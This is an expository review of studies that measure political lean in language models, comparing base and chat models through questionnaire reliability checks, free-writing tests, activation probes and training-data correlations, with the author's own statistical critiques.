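Repetition and paraphrase are the easiest checks, but a model whose answers don't depend on the statements can pass both. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout repeated its answers to personality questionnaires about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people, yet it gave contradictory answers to opposing items about 21 per cent of the time. Some of these pairs may not be true contradictions, since a person can be outgoing at work and shy at parties. Still, a model can repeat its answers more consistently than a person does without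 having coherent views.

Of the 12 early Political Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, only three tested robustness in any way other than repeating the questions. In one of them, Hartmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a version of the test with negated propositions. The model stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant but moved substantially closer to the centre, so part of its original score probably came from how the propositions were phrased.

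### Testing answers to European policy questions

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) applied all these checks to the same 239 political statements, which came from European voting-advice questionnaires, and also used the political parties' answers to them. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement. Native speakers wrote a negated version containing a word like "not", and an opposite version that reversed the meaning without such a word, usually by changing the main verb or adjective.

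The researchers gave six instruction-tuned models every version of each statement, using six different instructions and both orders of the two answer labels, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. A statement counted as reliable if the answer stayed the same when the statement was paraphrased or the labels were swapped, reversed when the statement was negated or given the opposite meaning, and clearly favoured one side across the samples. To meet the last condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of favourable answers had to exclude both 0.45 and 0.55, which takes roughly 22 matching answers out of 30.

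Six students answered 50 of the statements and their variants for comparison. The table shows Cohen's kappa between answers to the original statements and to each variant. Kappa should be high for paraphrases, which should get the same answer, and well below zero for negated or opposite statements, which should get the opposite answer.

| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
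| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Reliability generally increased with model size. Llama 2 70B clearly favoured one answer on more than 80 per cent of the statements, while Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 did so on about 40 per cent. The 70B model was as consistent as the students on paraphrases but only about half as consistent on negations. Either a tendency to agree or a tendency to overlook the word "not" would produce this pattern. The two 7B models did no better than random answers on the negated and opposite statements.

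The team also found that a model that always agreed with the statements would side with the left and centre, because left-wing and centrist parties tended to agree with them and right-wing parties tended to disagree. To keep a tendency to agree from skewing the results, the researchers analysed agreeing and disagreeing answers separately. The models matched left-wing parties best in both sets, but the researchers consider the left lean reliable only in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, the two largest models.

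In their reliable answers, Llama 2 13B and the two larger models favoured a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also tougher law and order. A single left-right score would hide this mix because the left-leaning and right-leaning views partly cancel out.

The researchers also tried base models, but report only that these models "do not produce any reliable answers", so they could not investigate whether training on human feedback had created the lean. They don't name the base models or say how often the models failed each check. The unreliable answers count against reading a base model's central score as a moderate opinion, because someone with moderate opinions should answer at least some statements consistently. But the prompts were plain instructions with no worked examples, a format that base models handle badly.

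The reliability test could also miss a weak lean. Suppose a model picked the left-wing answer 55 per cent of the time on every statement. With 30 sampled answers per statement, it would clearly favour the left on only about 3 per cent of statements, yet its average over all 239 would be about eight standard errors from zero. If that average held up under negation and shuffled labels, the model would have a real lean even if none of its individual answers were reliable. The finding therefore rules out firm positions in the base models tested, but not a slight tendency.

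### Strong answers with no direction

Debevc and colleagues looked at individual answers from eight Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 300 versions of the Political Compass prompt and took the most probable answer to each proposition. All eight models are instruction-tuned, so the results don't show where base models stand, but the same method would work on them.

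They then calculated extremeness, the share of answers that are "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", and directional agreement, the share that point towards a chosen side, here the libertarian left. Random answers would give 0.50 on both. The researchers calculated directional agreement so that a model that always agrees also gets 0.50.

| | Extremeness (economic, social) | Directional agreement (economic, social) |
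|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61, 0.57 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to answer as a centrist | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.71 |

The 1B model scores near the centre of the compass, but nearly four fifths of its answers are strong, and these point left and right equally often. The 27B model, by contrast, gives mild answers in its centrist role. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn against reading a small model's central score as centrism. Their design also averages over reversed options and labels, so a model that only follows letters or positions must score zero.

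Directional agreement of 0.50 could be noise, or it could come from a model with firm left-wing views on half the propositions and firm right-wing views on the other half. The 1B model stayed at 0.50 when the prompt told it to answer as a libertarian leftist, an authoritarian rightist or any of the other assigned roles, which strengthens the case for noise. But a base model may not follow such instructions anyway, so a more direct check would be whether it gives the same answer to each proposition under different prompts.

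In the Gemma family, directional agreement on economic propositions rose with model size, from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.61 and 0.71. The researchers suggest that larger models may score further from the centre because they respond better to the propositions, not necessarily because they are more ideological. This could also explain part of the difference between a base model and its chat version.

### Is the test a spinning arrow?

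Röttger and colleagues concluded that the Political Compass and similar tests, when applied to language models, "may resemble spinning arrows more than reliable instruments". They set the temperature to zero, so the variation they found came from changes to the prompt. Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions across ten near-identical wordings, and GPT-3.5 did so for 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view".

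They also had the two models write short opinion pieces, such as a blog post, instead of choosing an option. The majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed the other way. This one-way shift suggests that some of the answers came from a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements or to disagree in opinion pieces.

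Rozado replied that the arrow "consistently points in a similar direction across test retakes, models, and tests", based partly on the low variation between retakes. But Rozado accepted that forcing models to choose from fixed answers is a more valid concern.

Chat models' scores lean in a consistent direction, which is good evidence that they are not just noise. Rozado found that 24 models from many different companies leaned left on most of 11 tests, which random answers would not produce. In Röttger and colleagues' own results, rewording moved the two models' scores around the left-libertarian quarter but never out of it. The direction of a chat model's score can therefore be fairly stable even when many of its individual answers are not. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on Rozado's finding to justify using the Political Compass as its only questionnaire.

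The reply doesn't work for base models, because their scores didn't lean consistently in one direction. The overall variation figure also mostly reflects chat models, which outnumbered base models 24 to five. Someone who answered a 30-statement test by tossing a coin would average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 9.1. That is 18.3 per cent of the mean, the same as the base models' median variation. The exact match is a coincidence, since Rozado's tests differ in length and scale, but the example shows that a model can score this consistently without having opinions.

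Rozado responds to worries about option order by arguing that different tests probably order their options differently, and that random answers produce central scores. This argument has a similar gap, because a model that favours one position isn't answering at random. If it always chose the first option on the Political Compass, it would score about 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis.

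Röttger and colleagues did not test base models. They suggest that looking for a model's own opinions makes more sense after post-training, which gives the model default positions. A base model has no such defaults, so answers that change with the wording of the question may accurately reflect how it behaves.

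## What politics appear when base models write freely?

Base models often fail to give one of a quiz's permitted answers, and when they do give one, the order and labels of the options can affect it more than the question does. Free writing avoids most of these problems because there are no options to choose from and no invalid responses. The researcher supplies an opening such as "Abortion access in America should be", and the model continues the text, which is what it was trained to do. Even GPT-2 can write a passable paragraph this way.

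Several studies report a mild left lean in what base models write, but the same models also produce fluent right-wing text when the opening text they are given points that way. The lean is hard to measure because researchers have to choose the openings, which carry information about who is writing, and judge which side each paragraph takes. They usually leave the judging to a classifier or a chat model.

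### GPT-2 and a classifier trained on news

In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration* (2021), Liu, Jia and colleagues wrote sentence openings with a blank for a first name, a US state or a political topic, such as "About voting, people from [state] will". They filled the blanks with 34 names, the 50 states and about 40 topics. GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) then continued each opening ten times, for 100 tokens each time, producing about 14,000 texts.

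To judge them, the researchers trained a classifier on articles from ten American news sources, including CNN, NPR, Fox News and Breitbart. They labelled each article liberal or conservative by its source, not its content. The classifier scores texts from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), and it reached an F1 score of 0.984 on the news data.

The sample continuations in the paper mostly lean left. Given an opening about marijuana, GPT-2 wrote that it "should be legal and not regulated". When an opening introduced Amy as a Republican and turned to voting, GPT-2 had her vote for Hillary Clinton. In an extended version published in 2022, the researchers describe GPT-2's writing as mostly liberal.

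A few selected examples are weak evidence and hard to interpret, as Amy's vote shows. A newspaper is more likely to run a story about a Republican who votes for Clinton than about one who votes for Trump. A model that has learned what newspapers publish could therefore write the sentence about Amy without being biased toward Clinton.

The main measure in the 2021 paper can't show a liberal lean either. For an option $o$, such as the states that usually vote Republican, the "indirect bias" is

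$$B(o) = W(X_o, X_{\text{all}}),$$

where $X_o$ is the set of classifier scores for texts about that option, $X_{\text{all}}$ is the set of scores for texts about all the states, and $W$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance. A model that wrote equally liberal text about every state would have an indirect bias of zero. So would a model that wrote equally conservative text about every state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't give a direction.

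It does show that GPT-2's politics changed with the subject. The distance was 4.27 for immigration, 2.68 for foreign policy and 0.66 for health care. It was 1.55 for Republican states and 1.05 for Democratic ones. (Two sets of scores between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1 apart, so these figures must be on some other scale, and they are useful only for comparison with each other.)

The classifier is another source of doubt because it learned to tell ten news sources apart, and those sources differ in more than politics. One of the conservative sources was Rush Limbaugh's radio show, so the classifier might have learned to associate chatty first-person speech with conservatives and polished reporting with liberals.

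A second experiment in the same paper gives some support to this worry. It used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2's word choices, rewarding text that a similar classifier couldn't identify as left or right. The measured bias fell by about three quarters, from 1.31 to 0.34. But when 170 online participants rated how biased the texts were on a scale from 1 to 7, the average fell only from 4.72 to 4.25. The classifier either missed biases that readers noticed or detected something that readers hardly see.

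Another study of GPT-2 got nearly the opposite result. According to HackerNoon's *Measuring Political Bias in GPT-2*, the researchers used 1,518 news articles, balanced by the outlets' political ratings, and had the model continue sentences. *How GPT-2 Gets More Politically Biased Over Time* reports that their classifier labelled 47.9 per cent of the untuned model's texts as centre and 46.8 per cent as right, which leaves about 5 per cent for left, the only other label. The researchers considered a model unbiased if its texts split evenly among the three labels, and concluded that GPT-2 favours the centre and right.

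Both studies used GPT-2, so the contradiction probably comes from the openings, the classifiers or both. A classifier trained on finished articles may also default to one label when given awkward machine-written text. One could check this by running each classifier on human-written passages cut to the same length. If those passages also came out 5 per cent left, the classifier would be responsible, not GPT-2.

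### Policy advice, party phrases and sentiment

The most extensive free-writing results for base models come from two think-tank studies by Rozado. The Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right British think tank, published *The Politics of AI* (2024), which covers Europe. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025). Both organisations argue for freer markets, and a finding of left-wing bias in AI suits their case, which is a good reason to check the method. Outsiders can check the American study because Rozado put its prompts, generated texts and labels online.

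The American study covers six base models, 20 chat models and two models that Rozado had fine-tuned to be left-wing or right-wing. Each model wrote 5,160 texts: 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, judges and journalists. The policy prompts included "Discuss ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning", followed by the topic.

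GPT-4o mini, a chat model from OpenAI, labelled every recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and every comment as positive, neutral or negative towards the person.

Rozado also compared the models' wording with that of politicians. From speeches in Congress between 2010 and 2022, Rozado took 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans use much more, such as "balanced budget". Let $P$ be the distribution of these 2,000 phrases in a model's writing, and let $D$ and $R$ be their distributions in the speeches of Democrats and Republicans. The score is

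$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, D) - \mathrm{JSD}(P, R),$$

and a negative score means that the model's phrasing is closer to the Democrats'. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

On all three measures, the base models leaned left, but much less than the chat models did. On quizzes, they again scored near the centre, although this time Rozado began each prompt with a few neutral questions and answers to show them the format. When Rozado combined the four results into one index, every base model was less biased than Gemma 1.1 2B, the least biased chat model, but the base models still averaged slightly left of centre.

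The American study describes the base models' lean only as "mild" or "milder". Rozado gives some figures for the European study in an online summary, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*. In that study, the models wrote about the six largest parties in each of 15 European countries, about mainstream ideologies such as social democracy, and about the far left and far right. The table shows the average sentiment, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

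| Subject | Base models: left, right | Gap | Chat models: left, right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | +0.09, −0.04 | 0.13 | +0.71, +0.15 | 0.56 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.21, −0.06 | 0.27 | +0.79, +0.24 | 0.55 |
| Far left and far right | −0.18, −0.46 | 0.28 | +0.06, −0.77 | 0.83 |

The base models' gap was about a quarter to a half the size of the chat models' gap, and always in the same direction. The base models' policy recommendations for the European Union were also slightly left of centre, while the models overall made left-leaning proposals more than 80 per cent of the time.

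On each measure, a score of zero may not mean politically neutral. This is clearest for the party phrases, where the model that Rozado had deliberately made right-wing used only slightly more Republican phrasing than Democratic. Rozado suggests that phrases favoured by Democrats, such as "health insurance", may simply be more common in everyday English than phrases like "marine corps". If so, an author with no politics would score as a Democrat, and a mild Democratic score for a base model might not indicate a left lean.

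Rozado validated the phrase measure on a million news articles, where it correlated strongly (0.80) with independent ratings of the outlets' slant. This correlation shows that the measure puts outlets in roughly the right order, but it would be just as high if every outlet's score were shifted to the left by the same amount.

Sentiment has a similar weakness, because Europe's largest right-wing parties include nationalist parties that attract a lot of hostile coverage. These could lower the average for the right even if writers treated mainstream conservatives and social democrats alike. The chat models' results partly fit this explanation, since their gap was only 0.12 for heads of government, who mostly come from mainstream parties. But it can't easily explain the gap for mainstream ideologies, which is about as large as the party gap in the chat models and larger than the party gap in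 the base models.

A reader commenting on Rozado's summary raised a different kind of problem with the policy task. People who write lists of things governments should do disproportionately want governments to do more. Sets of policy recommendations appear mainly in reports by charities and academics and in newspaper columns, and libertarians write few of them. A base model that continues such a text in a left-wing direction may be correctly predicting how texts in that genre usually continue.

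The same reader suggested giving base models the start of a sentence, such as "In conclusion, political leaders should", instead of an instruction. That would suit them better, because "Discuss ways in which…" looks like an essay question, and a base model might well continue with another one.

### Can incoherent writing explain the mild lean?

Base models wrote a lot of incoherent text in response to Rozado's prompts. On the quizzes, GPT-3.5 could mark an answer as invalid, but the labels for free writing had no such category, so even a garbled recommendation had to be labelled left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Rozado warns that the base models' lean may only appear mild because of this noise.

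Suppose that base models had the same gap in sentiment as chat models when they wrote coherently, and that GPT-4o mini labelled all incoherent texts as neutral. If a share $q$ of the texts is incoherent, the measured gap is $(1-q)$ times the gap in the coherent texts. For this to fully explain the base models' smaller gaps, $q$ would have to be about 77 per cent for parties, 51 per cent for mainstream ideologies and 66 per cent for the far left and far right. These shares are high but not absurd, given that 42 to 60 per cent of base models' quiz answers were invalid in Rozado's earlier study. So the figures don't rule out that base models lean as strongly as chat models.

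This kind of noise makes a lean look smaller but can't create one. Incoherent writing could produce the left lean only if GPT-4o mini labeled it unevenly, for example by marking a garbled paragraph about the far right as negative because of the topic alone. The data are public, and having people label a sample of the incoherent texts would settle the question.

### One model with many voices

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) treated GPT-3 as thousands of authors, whereas averages like Rozado's treat a base model as one. The study used davinci, a base model whose poll answers were later found to be most like those of moderates. Its human data came mainly from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters.

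For each respondent in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 surveys, the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as age, race, gender, state, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed the text with how that person voted. The correlation between the simulated and real votes was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. GPT-3's training text ends before the 2020 election, so it could not have learned the 2020 votes from news reports about the result. In another experiment, GPT-3 listed words describing Democrats and Republicans, again in the voices of survey respondents.

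Argyle and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 has many biases, each tied to a particular group of people, and that giving it the right backstory brings out the matching group's bias. This is close to the view of Marks and colleagues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters.

Most backstories included labels, such as "conservative Republican", that made the person's vote easy to guess, so the correlations are less impressive than they look. The fit was much weaker for independents, whose votes GPT-3 had to predict from the other details. Similarly, Haller and colleagues found that the Llama base models inferred little about a Swiss politician's views from 60 answers without a party label. Base models seem to adopt a political voice more readily when the text names it than when they have to infer it from hints.

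A model's predictions can also correlate highly with people's votes and still lean towards one party overall. Suppose half of a sample voted Republican, and a model gives each of these people a 70 per cent chance of voting Republican and everyone else a 10 per cent chance. Its predictions separate the two groups perfectly, so their correlation with the actual votes is 1. But the predicted Republican share is 40 per cent, ten points too low.

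We can describe what a backstory does with a standard identity from probability. If $v$ stands for a kind of author, then

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{opening}) = \sum_v P(v \mid \text{opening}) \; P(\text{text} \mid v, \text{opening}).$$

A detailed backstory puts nearly all the probability on one kind of author, while an opening like "I think" leaves it spread over many. The formula separates which author the opening suggests from what the model has that author write, which free-writing studies usually mix together. It doesn't imply that the model carries out this calculation internally.

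### Eighty-four openings for Llama 3.1 8B

An opening that doesn't describe its author can also lead a base model to write in a political voice. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 openings on contested issues, historical events, scientific topics and everyday matters, such as the best way to cook a steak.

After "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model wrote in the voice of the conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and limited government. After "The ACLU fights for", it switched to "we" and wrote like a member of the civil liberties group. Its completions defended abortion access but attacked Medicare for All. They also described diversity programmes in the federal government as "not only a good idea" and Donald Trump's presidency as a disaster for the environment. The chat version stayed neutral on all the political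 openings, but gave similar advice to the base model on a non-political topic, steak.

Some of these voices are easy to predict from the opening. People who write "The Heritage Foundation promotes" are often quoting the foundation's own material. Supporters of abortion rights use the phrase "abortion access" much more than opponents do, so it partly indicates the writer's side. The right-wing continuation of "Medicare for All would" is harder to explain, because the name comes from the proposal's supporters and nothing in the opening obviously suggests an opponent. A fair test would have people predict the side of each continuation before the model writes it, since it's easy to say afterwards that the opening implied a right-wing voice.

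Tam describes the text and quotes examples, but doesn't count how many continuations leaned left or right. The examples lean left overall, but Tam chose them to illustrate the contrast between the two models, so they can't be used to estimate a lean.

The numerical part of the study uses the linear probe that Tam had trained on congressional tweets. If $h$ is the list of 4,096 activations at layer 18 and $\hat{\omega}$ is the direction that separates the two parties' tweets, an opening's score is

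$$s = h \cdot \hat{\omega},$$

which measures how far the model's activations point along that direction. Positive scores are on the Republican side. Tam took the scores from the openings themselves, not from the continuations.

| Scores on the 84 openings | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

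The base model's scores are more than three times as spread out as the chat version's, partly because the opening about the Heritage Foundation scored 1.253, almost five standard deviations above the average. Without that opening, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the chat version's. The scores also seem to match the text. The openings about the ACLU and abortion access, which led to left-wing continuations, scored −0.500 and −0.486.

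The base model's average score of 0.101 isn't evidence of a slight Republican lean. The probe comes from the chat version, and post-training changed how that version represents text. Tam also warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan.

The openings' scores are implausibly high compared with the tweets' scores. When Tam ran the tweets through the chat version, the Republican ones averaged 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097. The base model's score for the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes" is about 12 standard deviations above that average, but four words that name a think tank can't be that much more partisan than the tweets of Republican politicians. Even the chat version's average for the openings, which include ones about steak and evolution, is 0.169, higher than the average for Republican tweets.

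The difference in spread doesn't depend on where zero lies, so this objection affects it less than it affects the averages. But the difference has other possible explanations. The base model's activations might vary more in every direction, not just this one, and measuring the spread along randomly chosen directions would test that. The chat version also tended to start a new sentence rather than finish the one it was given, which suggests it received the opening as a message from a user. If so, the two models processed different text around the same words, which could explain part of the difference.

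Tam also looked for politics in the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Tam trained one with 32,768 features on the activations for the tweets and found five features that responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. In the base model, these features were active on a few openings. The anti-Biden feature responded to the Heritage Foundation. A feature for social justice advocacy responded to abortion, the ACLU and Planned Parenthood, but also to openings about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. In the chat version, none of the five features was active on any of the 84 openings.

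The breakfast example shows that the feature labels shouldn't be taken too literally. Still, both the features and the text show that the base model's politics appear with some openings and not others. Tam's results give no evidence of a political position that the model keeps across openings.

### Why the openings decide the average

If each opening brings out its own mixture of voices, a base model's average lean depends on which openings the researcher uses. Let $\ell(o)$ be the average lean of the continuations of opening $o$, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and let $w(o)$ be the share of the test that uses that opening. The overall lean is

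$$L = \sum_o w(o)\,\ell(o).$$

The same model can get different average scores depending on the mix of openings. Suppose its continuations average −0.6 on openings like the one about abortion access and +0.5 on openings like the one about Medicare for All. With equal numbers of each, the model scores −0.05 and looks centrist. It scores −0.38 if 80 per cent of the openings are of the first kind, and +0.28 if 80 per cent are of the second.

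Sampling more continuations from the same openings doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of openings, just as repeating a quiz question doesn't remove the effect of its wording. If $\ell(o)$ varies between openings with a standard deviation of 0.5, a test with ten randomly chosen openings has a standard error of about 0.16, however many continuations the researcher samples. With 84 openings, the standard error falls to about 0.05. Rozado's 810 policy recommendations per model are a smaller sample than they seem, because they cover only 27 topics and all come from prompts that ask for policy advice.

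A larger random sample of openings would reduce this error, but it isn't obvious what population to sample from. One possibility is to give the model no opening, let it generate text freely, and judge the texts that turn out to be political. A model that had learned its training data well would produce roughly the same mix of political writing as the data contain. The result would be a real property of the model, but it would mostly reflect the politics of the people who wrote the training text.

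Matched pairs of openings would come closer to measuring a lean in the model itself. A researcher could write one opening in each side's language, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "Unborn children in America should be", and count how often the continuation stops supporting the side it started on. If the model had no lean, this would happen about equally often for both sides. GPT-2's text in which Amy, a Republican, votes for Clinton would be evidence of a left lean if Democrats in the same kind of text voted for Trump less often than Republicans voted for Clinton.

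Liu and colleagues could have run such a test, because their openings included matching sentences about Democrats and Republicans. But the measure they calculated from them, which they call direct bias, is the absolute difference between two distances. It shows that GPT-2 treated the two kinds of opening differently, by 0.63 for states and 1.95 for political topics, but not which party's voice GPT-2 maintained better.

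## Do recent base models already take the sides that their chat versions take?

In earlier comparisons, base models mostly scored near zero and their chat versions scored further left. Two hypotheses could explain this. The creation hypothesis is that base models have no lean, and post-training gives them one through example answers or raters' preferences. The inheritance hypothesis is that base models already have a lean from their pretraining text, but they answer questions so badly that it hardly shows until tuning teaches them to answer.

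An overall score near zero is consistent with a lean that comes from either pretraining or post-training, so it helps to test a base model issue by issue. If post-training creates the lean, the base model's stances on issues such as welfare, migration or policing should be close to zero or lean in random directions, and they should match the chat version's direction only about half the time. If the lean comes from pretraining, the base model should take the same side as its chat version on most issues, but more weakly.

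In its simplest form, inheritance also predicts how much weaker. Suppose the chat version always gives a meaningful answer, while the base model does so a share $q$ of the time and otherwise answers at random. If nothing else separates them, the base model's stance on each issue $p$ is

$$s_{\text{base}}(p) = q \cdot s_{\text{chat}}(p).$$

With $q = 0.25$, chat stances of 0.8 on environmental protection and 0.4 on welfare would shrink to 0.2 and 0.1. A base model that scored 0.2 and −0.1 would not fit this pattern. Both hypotheses could be partly true, since pretraining might produce a mild lean that post-training strengthens.

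### Eight policy issues and three model families

Ceron and colleagues ran a test of this kind, most recently in a September 2026 revision of their paper. They used Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose developers have published the pretraining text. The three collections of text don't overlap. For Olmo 3, they tested the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation and after a final round of reinforcement learning. They tested only the base models of Falcon2 and Pythia.

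The questions were the 239 European voting-advice statements from the 2024 reliability study, with the same paraphrases, negations and reversals. Each model gave 2,160 answers per statement. Every statement bears on one or more of eight policies, such as an expanded welfare state or a restrictive migration policy. The stance of model $m$ on policy $p$ is

$$\text{Stance}(p, m) = \frac{1}{|J_p|} \sum_{j \in J_p} a_{p,j} \, r_{m,j}.$$

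Here $J_p$ is the set of statements about the policy that the model answered. The value $a_{p,j}$ is 1 if agreeing with statement $j$ means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The model's response to the statement, $r_{m,j}$, is on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that agrees with free childcare 60 per cent of the time and disagrees 40 per cent of the time has a response of 0.2 on that statement, which counts as mild support for the welfare state. A stance near 1 or −1 means that the model consistently takes one side, and a stance near zero means that it takes each side about equally often.

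Olmo 3 base took the same sides as its tuned versions, but more weakly. The models generally favoured more welfare, environmental protection, international cooperation and minority rights, and opposed free-market economics, budget cuts and limits on migration. Their stances on law and order were very weak. Of the eight stances, two were not statistically significant for Olmo 3 base, two for Falcon2 and four for Pythia. Falcon2 took mostly the same sides as Olmo 3, but Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration and took no clear side on foreign or financial policy.

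The Olmo 3 result is the best evidence for inheritance so far, because it compares the same model family on the same questions at each training stage. The base model's direction matches the chat version's on all eight issues, but the issues aren't independent, and any slight leftward tilt would produce all eight matches at once. The result is therefore closer to one finding, that Olmo 3 base tilts slightly left, than to eight. The probability of eight matches by chance would be 1 in 256 only if the base model's directions were independent coin tosses.

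The 2024 study reported that base models gave no reliable answers to these statements. That is compatible with this tilt, because the study's test could miss a weak lean.

A habit of agreeing with statements might explain part of the tilt. Each statement comes in six versions. Four of them (the original and three paraphrases) point the same way, while the negation and the reversal point the other way. If all six count equally, a model that always agrees gets a response of $(4 - 2)/6 = 0.33$ in favour of the original statement. If 70 per cent of the welfare statements favoured more welfare, that model would have a stance of $(0.7 - 0.3) \times 0.33 = 0.13$ in favour of more welfare, even with no political leaning. In the 2024 study, a model that always agreed would have sided with left-wing and centrist parties, so the habit could push a score in the observed direction. It would explain all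 of Olmo 3's stances only if the statements on migration and budgets mostly opposed restrictions and cuts. Separate scores for the original and reversed statements would show whether the habit explains the tilt.

### How much do the correlations with training text add?

Ceron and colleagues also compared the models' stances with those in their training data. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and had GPT-5.4 mini, a chat model, label whether each document supported or opposed each policy. The stance of the text is $(S - O)/(S + O)$, where $S$ is the number of supporting documents and $O$ is the number of opposing ones. For every right-leaning document, there were 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning ones in the pretraining datasets and 4.46 to 6.28 in the post-training datasets.

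| Model | Text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Main pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after supervised tuning | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference optimisation | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

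Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per policy, so the intervals are wide. The rise from 0.91 to 0.96 after supervised tuning is well within them. Pythia's correlation isn't significant.

The way the policies are defined also raises the correlations. The left-wing position is to support four of the policies and oppose the other four, so a model and a text that both lean left will tend to have positive scores on the same four policies and negative scores on the rest. The table compares the stances in RefinedWeb, calculated from the published document counts, with those of a hypothetical model that leans left by the same amount on every policy.

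| Policy | RefinedWeb | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | +0.59 | +0.10 |
| Liberal society | +0.52 | +0.10 |
| Expanded welfare state | +0.36 | +0.10 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.41 | −0.10 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.49 | −0.10 |

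The correlation between these two columns is 0.91, even though the invented model ignores every difference between the issues. It would still be 0.91 if the model's stances were ten times smaller. Falcon2's actual correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, which mainly confirms that the text and the model both lean left on most of the issues. To test whether the model follows the text issue by issue, the researchers could recode every policy so that a positive score always means left, and recalculate the correlation.

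There are small signs that the models' answers match their training text. Ceron and colleagues point out that the stance on law and order is the weakest in both. Pythia's odd result on migration also fits its training text fairly well, because the Pile is split almost evenly, with 459 documents in favour of restricting migration and 533 against.

Even a high correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data would not show that the stances came from that particular data, because the four pretraining datasets have nearly the same stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. Olmo 3 base correlates at 0.92 with its main pretraining data, which correlates at 0.95 with the Pile. Given those two correlations, Olmo 3 base must correlate with the Pile at about 0.76 or higher, although it never trained on the Pile. That correlation could even be higher than the 0.92 with its own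 data.

Ceron and colleagues accept that their correlations don't establish a cause. The experiment that continued RoBERTa's pretraining on partisan text is better evidence that training text can shift a base model's political leaning. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found a similar link between pretraining text and models' positions on 32 US Supreme Court cases, and no significant link with post-training data. This supports the view that chat models inherit their positions from pretraining, but the paper tested only models that had already gone through post-training.

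Invalid answers are another weakness. The stance formula leaves out statements that a model didn't answer, and Ceron and colleagues blame invalid answers for Pythia's weak correlation.

Only Olmo 3 has versions from every stage of training, so the evidence that a base model and its tuned versions take the same sides comes mostly from one model family. In an appendix, the same analysis of OLMo 2 13B shows very similar patterns. This makes a fluke less likely, but the same developers built both models with similar methods.

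### Does tuning reveal a stance or supply one?

If tuning supplies a model's political lean rather than just making an inherited one visible, political tuning data should move the model's score more than neutral data does. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* tested this by fine-tuning four models on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass Test under ten prompts and several generation settings, which produced 2,693 completed tests.

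Four models, four tasks and two axes give 32 possible shifts for each kind of data. Of these, 26 were significant with neutral text and 24 with political text. A change in a model's compass score after tuning therefore doesn't necessarily come from political content.

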